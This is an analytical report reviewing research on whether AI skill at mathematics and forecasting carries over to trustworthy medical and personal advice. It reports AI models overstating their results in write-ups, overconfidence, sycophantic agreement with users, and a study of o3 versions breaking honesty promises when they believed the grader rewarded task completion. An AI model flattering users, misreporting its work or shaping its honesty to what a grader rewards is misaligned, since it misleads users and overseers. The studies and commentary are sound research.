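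AI's improvement at forecasting may not have come from mathematical skill. Forecasts can be scored, so developers can train systems on past questions and keep the ones that do best. AI would then get better at forecasting even if mathematical skill didn't help. To separate these explanations, researchers could check whether, among models of similar size and age, the best at mathematics are also the best at forecasting. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the group had recently added forecasting to the tests it tracks, which may make this comparison easier.

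Forecasting questions also leave out much of what makes advice hard. Even with perfect forecasts of how staying and leaving would turn out, the person with the failing marriage would still have to decide how much loneliness is worth risking for a chance of a happier life.

### Good engineering and poor research

Research involves choices that can't be tested when they are made, such as which idea to pursue and when to abandon it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of AI use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

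The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like those of the human researchers, then dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their AI budget unspent.

The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than changing the research. Spotting a bad plan and finding a better one therefore seem to be separate skills, and people who need advice often need help with the second.

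Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one project with a different company's model produced nearly all the same failures, so they weren't limited to one system. Still, many human researchers fail to meet the high standard of a top conference, and that doesn't make them poor advisers on everyday matters.

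*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reports a similar weakness. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. The researchers could measure success with a number, so a lack of checking can't explain the failure. Invention may be hard for these models whether or not anyone can check the result.

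Overstated results are a particular problem in an adviser. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident. In another experiment, models could accept or decline jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The jobs were chosen so that each model could do half of them. After a run of jobs, some models became much choosier and earned more, but all still overestimated their chances.

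More capable models were generally no better at telling which tasks they could do, although Claude models improved. These models are now more than a year old, and Barkan and colleagues gave most of them no time to reason before estimating their chances of success. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more skilled models know their own limits better. Cooke's method for weighting experts would give little weight to an adviser so often overconfident.

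### Easy questions and repeated tries

People may expect an AI system that proves famous theorems to be reliable on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

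The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On average, they were consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family for 86% of families. Small error rates add up. A model that is right 97% of the time has an 89% chance of answering all of four independent questions correctly, and a 54% chance with twenty. A long conversation about a marriage could easily contain twenty claims that matter.

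However, the results exaggerate the danger for ordinary advice. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Pictures also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, while most people seeking advice about their marriage describe the problem in words. One good answer is still weak evidence of reliability, because the same model might answer a slightly reworded question differently.

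### Checkable tests and uncheckable advice

The most serious objection to the case for transfer is that researchers derive the general factor from tests with answer keys or other agreed ways of scoring. Even the ethics questions in Ilić and Gignac's study were multiple choice. A strong common factor across such tests shows only that skill at one checkable task predicts skill at others. Advice that can't be checked might depend on the same factor, but the analysis can't show that it does.

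The choice of tests adds to the problem. Epoch AI includes only tests scored between 0 and 1, which excludes rankings based on head-to-head contests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the strong factor it finds as a sign that many existing tests measure the same thing. Adding more similar tests would make the factor look firmer without making it any more relevant to advice.

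One reply is that people can grade work that has no answer key, and AI has had some success at such work. Kirgis and colleagues describe an earlier system, AI Scientist-v2, which submitted three papers for blind review at a 2025 workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold.

Noise in human grades can hide a real link between skills. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, about half the variation in scores was subjective. If the true correlation between mathematical skill and the quality of research papers were 0.8, and only half the variation in grades reflected quality, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.8 × √0.5, or 0.57, even with a perfect measure of mathematical skill. A modest correlation with graded work is therefore compatible with strong transfer of skill between fields.

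More graders would reduce this noise but wouldn't remove a bias they share. If most people prefer advice that is confident, well written or flattering (sycophantic), a model can earn high grades for advice that serves them badly. More capable models may also be more persuasive, so mathematics scores and advice grades could rise together even if the advice got no better.

Graders who know how a case turned out would be harder to fool. Researchers could give the same past cases, without the outcomes, to many models with different levels of mathematical skill, then have specialists grade the advice using the full records. That could work where good records exist, as in some medical cases. In a case about a marriage, the specialists would know what the couple did and how it turned out, but they would still have to guess what would have happened if the couple had acted differently.

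## Medical advice

Medicine is only partly checkable. Researchers can count the cancers that a screening programme missed, but someone who asks a chatbot about a headache and feels better by morning has learned very little about whether the advice was good.

### Counting missed cancers

The best evidence for medical AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan as usual. In the other, an AI system determined whether each scan needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists look for cancers.

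The researchers then counted interval cancers, which doctors find after a screening scan has missed them and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. That difference could easily be chance. The trial mainly aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so, since the data were compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both cases.

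People are therefore justified in trusting this system to read mammograms, even though no woman in the trial could tell from her own result whether AI had helped her. Someone who trusts a chatbot's advice about a lump because they heard that AI finds more breast cancers is relying on a different system, and for a task other than reading mammograms.

### Describing symptoms to a chatbot

A person who tells a chatbot they feel dizzy may leave out relevant facts, and the chatbot has to recognize that they are missing. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on this problem, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It used real medical exchanges, rewritten so that the patient revealed the facts in up to three stages. At each stage the model could ask for more information, suggest self-care, or recommend a routine appointment or urgent care.

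On average, the models asked for more information in only 19% of the cases that called for it. When Hua and colleagues added an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the figure rose to 33.5%. The most common mistake was recommending a routine appointment too early. Models did better when the patient had already said everything relevant. With the added instruction, they chose the right action 74% of the time at that stage, compared with 58% across all stages.

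The instruction also shifted some errors from one kind to another. GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 15.7% of urgent cases without the instruction and 9.8% with it. But the share of cases in which the model sent people to a doctor unnecessarily or too soon rose from 43% to 57%.

The test probably makes the models look worse at asking questions than they are. When asked about dizziness, ChatGPT gave self-care advice, listed the signs of an emergency and only then asked what else was wrong. The reply contained the right questions, though Hua and colleagues reasonably object that a dizzy person may not read that far. They also limited replies to 300 tokens (roughly 225 words), which may have cut off some questions at the end. A doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee, rather than a panel of doctors, settled the disputed cases.

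A chatbot can be built to ask patients about their medical history before it gives advice. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a clinic study in which doctors supervised every conversation. No conversation met the safety criteria the researchers had set in advance for stopping it, but the doctors stepped in to correct or add to up to six of them. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group.

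### A disputed figure for emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot, in January 2026. About 40 million people a day were soon using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Researchers at Mount Sinai's medical school tested it on 60 scenarios, varying each in 16 ways, for instance by adding a relative who played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in more than half of the emergencies. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting.

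*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exact figure, 51.6%, came from only four of the 60 scenarios. Two described asthma attacks and two described a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each scenario had 16 versions, and 33 of the 64 answers were not urgent enough. On the standard version of all 60 scenarios, 80% of ChatGPT Health's answers fell within the range doctors had accepted, compared with an average of 81.8% for six other leading models.

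The original test also made the chatbot choose a letter from A to D and didn't let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their own asthma case and gave it to Gemini 3.1 Pro 25 times with lettered choices and 25 times letting it answer in its own words. Gemini never chose the letter for emergency care, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 of the answers it worded itself.

The same researchers got the opposite result when they rewrote the original four emergencies as a patient might describe them. The six models' advice counted as too slow in 50% of free-text answers, compared with 17% under the original format. All the slow answers advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring treated as a delay of 24 to 48 hours. Many also advised going to hospital if the patient noticed a particular sign. A better scoring system can't settle whether same-day care is good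 enough for a person struggling to breathe, because that is a medical question.

Outside those four cases, about one answer in five was still too urgent or not urgent enough. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports a test in which a fifth of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". The two figures measure different faults, since advice to see a doctor a week too early is wrong but not dangerous.

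These tests show that the advice is imperfect, but none of them measured what users believed. The results support the fourth premise only if people think the advice is better than it is.

### Passing the exam and seeing the patient

Medical exam results are a more obvious reason to trust a chatbot's medical advice than mathematical proofs are. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* notes that advanced models match or exceed trained doctors on certification exams for kidney specialists, but that the research showing this relies on multiple-choice questions. Exam questions normally supply the relevant facts, whereas a patient may leave them out or may have already decided what is wrong.

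*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on diagnosing 1,273 cases based on the American medical licensing exam. Turning each case into an ordinary conversation changed a model's accuracy by no more than six percentage points. But accuracy fell markedly for all six models when the simulated patients reasoned in a biased way. A real patient might be convinced that a chest pain is indigestion and mention only the symptoms that fit. The difficulty seems to come from misleading patients rather than from conversation itself.

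Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) reports a similar gap in 21 models, which were much better at reaching a final diagnosis than at the open-ended reasoning that comes before it, when a doctor has a vague complaint and a list of possibilities.

AI has also outperformed doctors on harder material than exams. Researchers at Harvard tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model, on cases used to train doctors and on the charts of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. According to M3 Global Research, its answers included the correct diagnosis, or a close one, about 80% of the time, more often than the doctors in the study. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* includes the researchers' caution that doctors also use scans and bedside examination. A professional had also already decided what was worth recording in each chart, and a person typing at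 home doesn't have that help.

General ability does seem to come with medical knowledge. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested five models on skin conditions. GPT-5 answered 92.7% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while Gemma 3, a much weaker model, answered 76.9%. On open-ended questions from case reports published after the models' training, GPT-5 scored 77.1% and Gemma 3 only 37.5%. These results are a good reason to prefer the stronger model for a question about a rash.

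Larger models had no visible advantage, however, in deciding what a patient should do next. In Hua and colleagues' test with the added instruction, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 chose correctly 63.9% of the time and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 62.1%. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 56.9% and the larger GPT-5.5 scored 56.1%. The gaps within each pair are too small to mean much. Newer models released since then may ask better questions. The evidence so far suggests that models' medical knowledge has improved faster than their tendency to find out what the patient hasn't said.

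### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias affects doctors as well as patients, though doctors should be harder to mislead because they can check an AI's answer against their own knowledge.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

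Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Since the advice was wrong in only half the cases, the loss on those cases may have been about 28 points. But every doctor had AI advice, so the trial can't separate the harm of being misled from the loss of good help. Doctors working alone might have scored somewhere in between.

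*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

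The radiologists' trust clearly exceeded the system's reliability, but much of it may have been warranted. If a radiologist began with no idea how accurate the system was, so that every accuracy from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely, the standard estimate after ten correct suggestions out of ten would be (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. Of the next 40 suggestions, 70% were correct. The system's good record at reading mammograms misled the radiologists, and skill at other tasks played no part.

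Studies that plant errors in AI advice also make AI look more dangerous than it is when real errors are rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists agreed with its error in 93 of those readings, but they had also been wrong without AI in 81 of the 93, so only 12 diagnoses went from right to wrong.

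Doctors, by contrast, often ignore good advice from AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, though GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial, AI did improve doctors' performance, but doctors working with it were not clearly better than the AI alone.

An experiment by Chanda and colleagues shows both kinds of mistake. They built CORA, an assistant that looks up and cites medical sources, and tested it with the model Llama 4 Scout. Forty-six dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing CORA's answers and citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

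In 219 decisions, either the doctor or CORA was right at first, but not both:

| Doctor's view of the citations | Who was right at first | Decisions | Doctor ended with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | CORA | 121 | 76.9% |
| At least one supports CORA | Doctor | 23 | 34.8% |
| None supports CORA | CORA | 50 | 34.0% |
| None supports CORA | Doctor | 25 | 92.0% |

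Chanda and colleagues stress the second row, where doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases because a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so a doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see its sources as supporting it.

The table also implies that the doctors trusted CORA too little overall. When they thought a citation supported CORA, it was right in 84% of these disagreements (121 of 144). Even when they thought no citation supported it, it was right in 67% (50 of 75). A doctor who had followed CORA every time would have scored about 87.5%, five points more than the doctors scored using their own judgment. But always following CORA would work only while it stayed this accurate, and nobody would catch its errors.

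### Whether patients can tell good answers from bad

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) argues that people seeking health information can't reliably verify a chatbot's reply, so their real decision may be whether to ask it at all.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how well people distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones. They took 150 questions that people had put to doctors on an online health service and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four doctors then graded the AI's answers, and put 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten answers without knowing who or what had written them:

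| Source of the answer | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Judged valid | Would follow it (1–5) | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 95% | 4.00 | 4.58 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 87% | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Doctor | 3.85 | 81% | 3.68 | 3.97 |

People trusted the less accurate AI answers, and were willing to follow them, about as much as the doctors' answers. They trusted them only 0.2 points less than the accurate AI answers, so trust did exceed reliability for the poor answers. But the "low accuracy" group included more than plain errors, since an answer could be placed there if one doctor marked it accurate and the other three marked it "maybe". The graders also knew that an AI had written the answers. In a further test, doctors who knew the source marked AI answers down, while those who didn't know found no significant difference in accuracy between the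 AI's answers and the human doctors'.

The AI's reputation can't explain the ratings in the table, because readers did not know that any answer came from an AI. Clear writing is a better explanation. The doctors' answers were often terse and hard to follow, and readers rated them lowest for both understanding and trust.

In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues told 100 people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of the true source. People trusted accurate AI answers more when they were labelled as a doctor's than when they were labelled as an AI's. If a belief that AI is generally brilliant had been inflating trust, the AI label should have raised it. The experiment predates three years of much better chatbots and a run of famous AI proofs, so the label might have a different effect now.

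More recent polls don't suggest that people trust AI health advice blindly. Health Populi (2026) reports that a third of American adults trust AI to provide reliable information on physical health, as do two in three of those who have used it for health. In a different poll, covered in The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026), only about a third of recent users said they trusted the accuracy of its health advice. The polls worded the question differently. Neither can show overtrust, because they measure how many people trust a chatbot, not how often people think it is right. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and two in three users trust it, every user might still have judged its accuracy correctly.

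### Why patients ask, and what happens next

Many people ask chatbots about their health for reasons unrelated to how clever they think the chatbots are. KFF's *Poll: 1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% of American adults had done so in the past year, mostly because they wanted a quick answer. Among these users, 19% gave the cost of seeing a doctor as a major reason, and 18% gave the lack of a regular doctor. Someone with no doctor may reasonably use a chatbot they only half trust. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence that people trust chatbots too much, and even weaker evidence that their trust comes from the chatbots' skill at coding or mathematics.

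A chatbot's manner also affects whether people trust its advice. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) showed people in urban India transcripts of chatbot consultations. Many judged the advice by whether the chatbot talked like their own doctor and whether the consultation ended in treatment. They often took advice to rest as doing nothing, and one asked why anyone would miss work to see a doctor who prescribed no tablet. Judging advice this way can lead people to distrust sound advice and trust a needless prescription.

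In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. They offered randomly chosen patients free use of a chatbot before their appointment. Only 17% of those patients used it.

The chatbot attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this reflects developers' fear of liability, since a harmful drug could lead to a lawsuit while an unnecessary test costs the developer nothing. Their explanation fits the pattern, but they did not test it by varying the chatbot's instructions.

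Patients brought the chatbot's advice to their consultations. Among everyone offered the chatbot, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Only 17% used it, so if the offer made no difference to people who ignored it, the share of users who received a prescription fell by about 27 points (4.6 / 0.17). The changes were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' views.

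This is good evidence that people act on a chatbot's advice, but errors in that advice would be hard to see here. Patients offered the chatbot were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, but the result was borderline, and they may have gone elsewhere or stayed at home. Chen and colleagues decline to say whether the changes did more good than harm. Antibiotics are known to be overused, but some patients may have gone without a drug they needed, and a patient who recovers slowly without one cannot know whether it would have helped.

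The chatbot also seems to have affected trust in doctors. In surveys, patients with access to it were less satisfied with their visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, though they bought their medicines and completed their tests about as often as other patients. Their doctors found them less compliant, but easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Shekar and colleagues varied what people knew about an AI's exam results, code or mathematics. Of these, exam results are the most likely to raise trust in medical advice, because people already treat exams as a reason to trust human doctors. But human doctors also spend years seeing patients under supervision after passing the exam, and people who trust a chatbot because of its exam results may wrongly assume that it has had similar training.

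## Personal and relationship advice

People who ask a chatbot whether to leave their spouse need an adviser that understands relationships and will tell them things they don't want to hear. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman separated these needs in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), which gives three grounds for trusting someone. Ability is skill in the relevant field. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person accepts, such as honesty. A chatbot may not want anything, but users can still ask whether its developer built it to serve their interests and whether it gives honest answers when they are unwelcome.

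A mathematical proof is evidence only of ability, since proof-checking software would accept the same proof from a liar. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman tie ability to a particular field, noting that someone highly competent at technical work may have little aptitude for dealing with people.

In an August 2023 survey, 1,506 Americans rated how capable AI was of various tasks in healthcare, education and the creative arts, and whether it would do them in people's best interests. They rated its ability above its benevolence in all three fields. Of the healthcare tasks, they gave therapy the lowest ratings on both. One respondent thought AI was very capable but worried about the people who programmed it.

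The gap between the two ratings is hard to interpret because the ability scale ran from "not at all capable" to "entirely capable", while the benevolence scale measured agreement with a statement. A 3 on one may not equal a 3 on the other. The survey also didn't cover relationship advice, though its low ratings for therapy fit Nikolova and Angrisani's finding of low trust in advances in AI that concern relationships.

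### How training can reward flattery

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It can arise in preference tuning, because the chatbot learns to side with users if raters prefer answers that take the rater's side.

Making the model more skilled need not cure this. Suppose raters judge an answer by its usefulness out of 10, plus a bonus of 2 points if it agrees with them. A weak model can write a candid answer worth 4 or a flattering one worth 3. The bonus lifts the flattering answer to 5, so training favours it. A strong model can write a candid answer worth 8 or a flattering one worth 7, and the bonus lifts the flattering one to 9. The strong model writes better answers of both kinds, but training still favours flattery. This happens whenever

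b > q_candid − q_flattering,

where b is the bonus for agreement and each q is how useful the answer looks to the rater. Skill can raise both values of q without widening the difference between them.

The difference is wider when raters can see that a flattering answer is false. Developers should therefore find it easier to remove sycophancy about facts than about people's conduct, and a small test fits that prediction. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never accepted a false premise or gave up a correct answer under pressure. But on open-ended personal questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 validated the user 80% of the time, while people did so 30% of the time. This result comes from only ten questions.

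Instructions can also change how sycophantic a model is. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes a test in which an AI judged 1,591 conflicts twice, once from each side. In 19% of the conflicts, it told both sides they were not at fault when given a persona designed to be objective. With a strongly sycophantic persona, that rose to 63%. A company could therefore make a chatbot much more flattering without making it worse at mathematics.

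### Pleasing the grader

Training on checkable tasks might make a model less candid. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some documents implied that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and others implied the reverse.

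Each copy then did a coding task that forced it to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and finishing the task. The early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time. The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so the late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

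If a chatbot treats the user's approval as its grade, it may be candid only with users who seem to want candour. Højmark and colleagues did not test this. They studied promises in coding tasks, using unreleased versions of an older model. They also warn that the behaviour may depend on context, so a model might reason about graders in coding work but not in ordinary chat. Their results still count against the assumption that a model becomes more candid as training makes it more capable.

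### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 AI models with people who had answered the same requests for advice and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. The gaps are in percentage points, according to a chart note in The Decoder, so the 49% figure is easy to misread. On everyday advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, more than twice as often.

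These rates cover only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected what the user had done, which for the typical model was 885 of 3,027 replies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint that counting the remaining replies in other ways still showed models endorsing users far more than people did.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the poster was at fault in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. One poster had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. A popular human reply, quoted by Fortune (2026), pointed out that the park expects visitors to take their rubbish home.

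The human figure for these posts is 0% only because Cheng and colleagues chose posts that the community had condemned. A second group of people would probably have excused some of the posters too. The researchers also checked their results against paid online workers' judgments and reached the same conclusion. A third set contained 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of those on which they took a clear position.

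### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such advice affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person the Reddit community had blamed in a conflict, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people described a real quarrel from their past and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

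The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after supportive replies than after critical ones, on scales of about seven points:

| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
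| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants' willingness to repair the relationship by apologising, trying to put things right and changing their own behaviour was 10% lower after a supportive conversation about a real quarrel, and 21% to 28% lower when the quarrel was imagined. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

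Flattery also made people think the chatbot was more capable, although the same model produced the conversations with and without flattery. This resembles the halo effect that Nisbett and Wilson found when a Belgian lecturer's warmth improved students' opinion of his accent. Users who attribute a chatbot's good advice to its intelligence may have formed that view of its intelligence because it agreed with them.

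These experiments had no neutral adviser, so they can't show how much of each difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. People who were told that they had behaved unacceptably might have become more willing to apologise and less willing to trust the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues note that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral comparison hard to design. Nobody established who was at fault in the real quarrels, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

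A later project did include a neutral AI, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to the flattering AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. This suggests that criticism produced part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found, although blame is a different measure from willingness to apologise.

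### Newer models and kinder criticism

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested are now old, and some kinds of flattery have become less common. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) describe tests by Kirgis et al. that scored overt praise and sycophancy in long conversations. Through the API, GPT-4o averaged 1.98 out of 3 and GPT-5 averaged 0.77. But Klem and Peters cite earlier work in which larger models were more sycophantic, so sycophancy has not simply fallen as models have grown.

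Klem and Peters tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the Reddit conflicts and found that all four still showed sycophancy. It was generally more common in the public apps than through the programmers' interface. Where the gap was largest, the odds of a sycophantic reply were about 7.6 times as high in the app. In one review, 96% of the 113 earlier studies mainly used the programmers' interface, so they may have underestimated how much sycophancy ordinary users receive.

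DeepSeek was a large exception to the pattern. When it judged the same conflict from each side, it cleared both people 82.3% of the time through the API and 43% in the app. An adviser could honestly clear both people, without flattery, because each person's account leaves out whatever looks bad for them. A good adviser would notice that it had heard only one side, but the test allowed only a verdict.

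Other measures of sycophancy may count tact as flattery. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had an AI rewrite human replies to show more understanding while still telling the poster that they were wrong. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, but standard measures rated them much more sycophantic. This criticism applies to measures of validation and softened language, which Klem and Peters also used. It doesn't apply to the 51% figure from Cheng and colleagues, because the models in that test gave only a verdict.

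Isley and colleagues also showed 200 people pairs of replies, and they rated the considerate versions of human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. Participants, including those who thought the poster was wrong, expected the poster to be more likely to listen to the considerate versions. Asking a model to be more considerate could also make it more deferential. The researchers avoided this by first anchoring the model to its own independent judgment, then asking it to be considerate.

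Greater skill could help with candour after all, if a stronger model is better at saying unwelcome things in a way that people accept. In the earlier example, raters would then find the candid answer more useful, and with enough skill that advantage would outweigh the bonus for agreement, though developers would still have to train for candour.

### Following the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a trial with 2,302 people from a representative British sample. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies with it. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it. Among everyone whose conversation turned to relationships, the figure was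 70.5%.

People said they followed advice at similar rates whether or not it was consequential, and more than 60% said they did so even when the stakes were high. Some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so talking about a personal problem added about 16 percentage points.

Following the advice did not leave people better off than chatting about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem had slightly lower well-being than the control group, perhaps because they had spent 20 minutes thinking about it. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Because both groups talked to an AI, the trial can't show whether its advice was better than a friend's advice or no advice. Advice can also be sound without raising well-being within three weeks, as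 when it leads someone to start a difficult conversation with their spouse.

Harmful advice was rare. The researchers used a filter, developed with doctors, career coaches and relationship counsellors, to catch it before participants saw it. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 people (about 1%) would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. At that rate, about 100,000 of every ten million people would receive one. The result is reassuring about ordinary conversations, but it may not hold for people in distress who seek advice over weeks, because the study covered only single sessions with the general public.

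Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). The article also reports allegations that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says in the article that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Even if the allegations are proved, they won't show how often such harm occurs.

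### The appeal of feeling understood

Supportive conversations do have benefits. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt more cared for and valued by a flattering AI than by a neutral one, and felt better after talking to it. Someone upset after a quarrel may need comfort more than a judgment about who was right. Luettgau and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people preferred personal advice from AI to advice from people who were not experts.

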